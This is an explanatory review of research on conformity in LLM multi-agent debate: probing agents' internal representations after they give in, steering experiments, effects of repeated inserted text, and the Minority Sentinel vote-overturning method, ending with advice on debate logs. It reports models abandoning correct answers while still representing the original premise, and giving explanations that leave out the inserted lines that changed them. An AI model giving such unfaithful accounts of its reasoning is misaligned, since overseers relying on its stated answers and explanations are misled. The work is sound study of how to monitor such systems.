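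The scores depend on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, Qwen3.5-4B scores 0.12 and the other three score zero. With the top 500, all four score between 0.21 and 0.70. In a direct comparison of ranks, the logit lens also ranks the original term above the control, and in Gemma it does so slightly better than the Jacobian lens. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the registered rule had selected layers where the Jacobian lens did better on the separate set of facts. The evidence that agents retain the middle term is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Jacobian lens is needed to find it.

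The Sagrada Familia example is also not typical of the data. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital, and in Qwen3.6-27B only 14 did. Most of the data come from other questions, such as which country a person's birth city is in. On these questions, agents that gave in also represented the middle term behind the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. But a country has many cities, so the peers' answer doesn't determine a particular city. Ni and Zou therefore do not claim that agents worked out the premise behind the wrong answer.

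How often agents gave in also depended on the peers' argument. When the peers stated a wrong middle term, between 8% and 97% of agents gave in, depending on the model, at least as many as when the peers stated only the wrong answer. When the peers stated the correct middle term and got only the second step wrong, between 0% and 24% of agents gave in.

### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

In these runs, the agent's first answer, "Madrid", stays in its context, so the agent could recover Spain from it. Ni and Zou therefore registered two further versions. One replaces the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". The other omits the agent's first turn, so the agent first answers after its peers.

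| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Gave in, no first turn | Score, answer hidden | Score, no first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.39 |

All four models represented the middle term even when they could not see their earlier answer, so they can compute it from the question while stating something else. This includes Llama, which had scored close to zero in the main runs.

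Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority on 89% of questions when its earlier answer was hidden and on 8% when that answer was visible, although the rest of the text was identical. A debate system that hides agents' previous answers can therefore produce far more agreement without better arguments.

### Trying to bring the original answer back

A represented fact may have no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers added the Jacobian-lens direction for the original middle term to the residual stream of agents that had given in:

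h′ = h + α‖h‖d

Here d is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the strength of the push. They then checked whether the most likely next token began the original answer.

As a control, pushing towards the original answer itself raised the share of agents returning to it from at most 4% to between 66% and 98%, so the technique worked in every model. Pushing towards the middle term was less effective. At α = 0.2, it brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated middle term. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

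These tests were not pre-registered, and Ni and Zou chose the best value of α afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B, the confidence intervals for the original and unrelated terms touch. The result for Gemma is hard to interpret because its middle term was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's. Gemma may not use the term at that point, or it may use it in a way that a push along one direction does not affect.

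### Representing a fact is not believing it

Ni and Zou call an agent that gives in but still represents the original term a "silent dissenter". They use "dissent" to mean a represented premise, not a belief. Similarly, a person can think of Spain while sincerely concluding that a question about the Sagrada Familia was a trick.

Another control suggests that reading "Sagrada Familia" does not alone make a model represent Spain. A coordinator ordered every agent to state a wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and nearly all complied. The question was still in the text, but the scores were 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when agents answered alone.

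The same control shows why a near-zero score proves nothing about an agent's view. Its agents were told what to say but given no reason to change their minds. An agent in that position may not work out its own answer, in which case there would be no middle term to find. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that its peers had persuaded it.

### How much of a change comes from the peers

Some agents that changed their answers in front of peers would have changed them anyway. Hao and colleagues measured how many, using a strict test for conformity that includes a rerun without peers. They used five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents at first disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw what their peers had chosen.

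Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so fewer than a third made a correct answer wrong. Telling the agents most prone to switching to think independently suppressed both the helpful and the harmful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Even when an agent changes its answer only after a message from a peer, the peer may have little to do with the change. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, took questions that six open models had answered correctly and inserted text before asking again. Each wrong answer was the model's own second choice.

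| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines, each from a numbered "Person" | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect therefore persisted when no speaker was named. In another test on two of the models, one unsigned line changed 91.6% of correct answers, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker. The scripted peers in *Silent Dissent* all repeat the same sentence, so repetition may explain some of the conformity in that study too.

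Saying that an unsigned line has "no speaker" may overstate the case, because a model could attribute the line to whoever wrote the prompt and therefore trust it more than a line from "Person 1". That would also fit the lower rate for numbered people. The experiment shows that a count of agreeing messages is poor evidence of independent support. The models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92, and their explanations usually cited the content of the question and left out the inserted lines, so neither their confidence nor their explanations exposed the problem.

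### When the minority should prevail

If agents give in too easily, a system might do better by protecting the minority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of models debate logic puzzles one character at a time, where knights tell the truth, knaves lie and spies may do either. Teams rarely moved from a wrong majority to the right answer in a round, but these changes contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind.

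Gemini 2.5 Flash agents left a wrong majority in 34.4% of cases, and agents using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute these rates to pressure from the majority. But under their definition, these agents already belonged to the wrong majority at the start of the round and may have shared its mistake. The figures therefore do not measure how often an agent abandons a correct answer to conform.

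The teams' accuracy rose, from 17% to 69% on the smallest puzzles. But Wu and colleagues did not compare the teams with agents that reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues' experiment included that comparison, and agents that read their peers' full reasoning reached the same majority-vote accuracy, 77.35%, as agents that reconsidered alone, while using 57% more tokens.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify when a majority vote should be overturned. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions separately and then debated for two rounds. They ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would therefore do far more harm than good.

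To detect signs that the majority is unreliable, the program extracts 22 features from the debate log, including which agents changed position, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o produces eight of these features by rating the arguments without being given the right answer. A set of decision trees, trained on labelled debates, then estimates the probability that the minority is right. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the program adopts the minority's answer.

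| Who decides on split votes | Flips to a correct minority | Other flips | Net change in accuracy, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority, always | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the log | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The program overturned few votes, but most of those changes were right. He and colleagues conclude that a judge model shares the debaters' blind spots, while behaviour during the debate provides a more independent signal. However, training could also explain the difference, because the program learned from labelled debates and GPT-4o did not. He and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each of six question sets using the same predictions they used to report the result, which probably makes the gain look larger. The losses may also look larger than they were, because the figures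 treat the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong, although on many questions both could be wrong.

The program also examines only votes that are still split at the end. If the third agent has given in, the vote is unanimous, so the program skips it, even if the agent's first answer was right.

Reading activations did not solve this problem when Ni and Zou tried it in unscripted debates among three copies of each of four models. They gave each agent a "latent vote" for the candidate answer that ranked best under the Jacobian lens. After one round of debate, the most common stated answer was right in 71% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, and the most common latent vote in 69% to 79%, with stated votes doing at least as well in every model.

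In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the accuracy of stated answers fell to 30% in the second round and was 44% in the third, while the accuracy of latent votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Conformity does not explain the fall. Of 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and only two adopted a peer's answer. Ni and Zou found no explanation.

### What a debate log should keep

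A debate log should keep the answer each agent wrote before reading the others', because a unanimous final vote can hide an earlier disagreement. If the refund agent's first answer was "pay $900", a reviewer can at least see that the agents did not all agree at the start.

Like an override record, the log also needs to contain the exact input behind each later answer. The results for Qwen3.5-4B show that this includes whether the agent could see its own earlier answer. The log needs to link each message to its source, because if two other agents copied the fraud agent's sentence, the refund agent read the same piece of evidence three times.

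If the engineer reruns the refund agent without its peers' messages, they must keep the original wording of the request to answer again. In one of Hao and colleagues' tests, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The engineer should also mark these runs as tests in the log so that nobody mistakes them for part of the debate.

For each round, the log should record who changed position, the reason given, and which arguments each agent endorsed. Minority Sentinel relied most on the endorsements. If a program can overturn the vote, the log should also include the original count, the program's probability and its threshold.

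Activation readings are optional and require access to the model's internals. An entry that includes one should name the lens, layers, cut-off and control term, because a different choice can change a score of 0.22 to zero. It should also describe what the reading found, such as "original term present" or "original term not found". A low score should not be labelled "agreed", because an agent that was only following orders can produce the same score.
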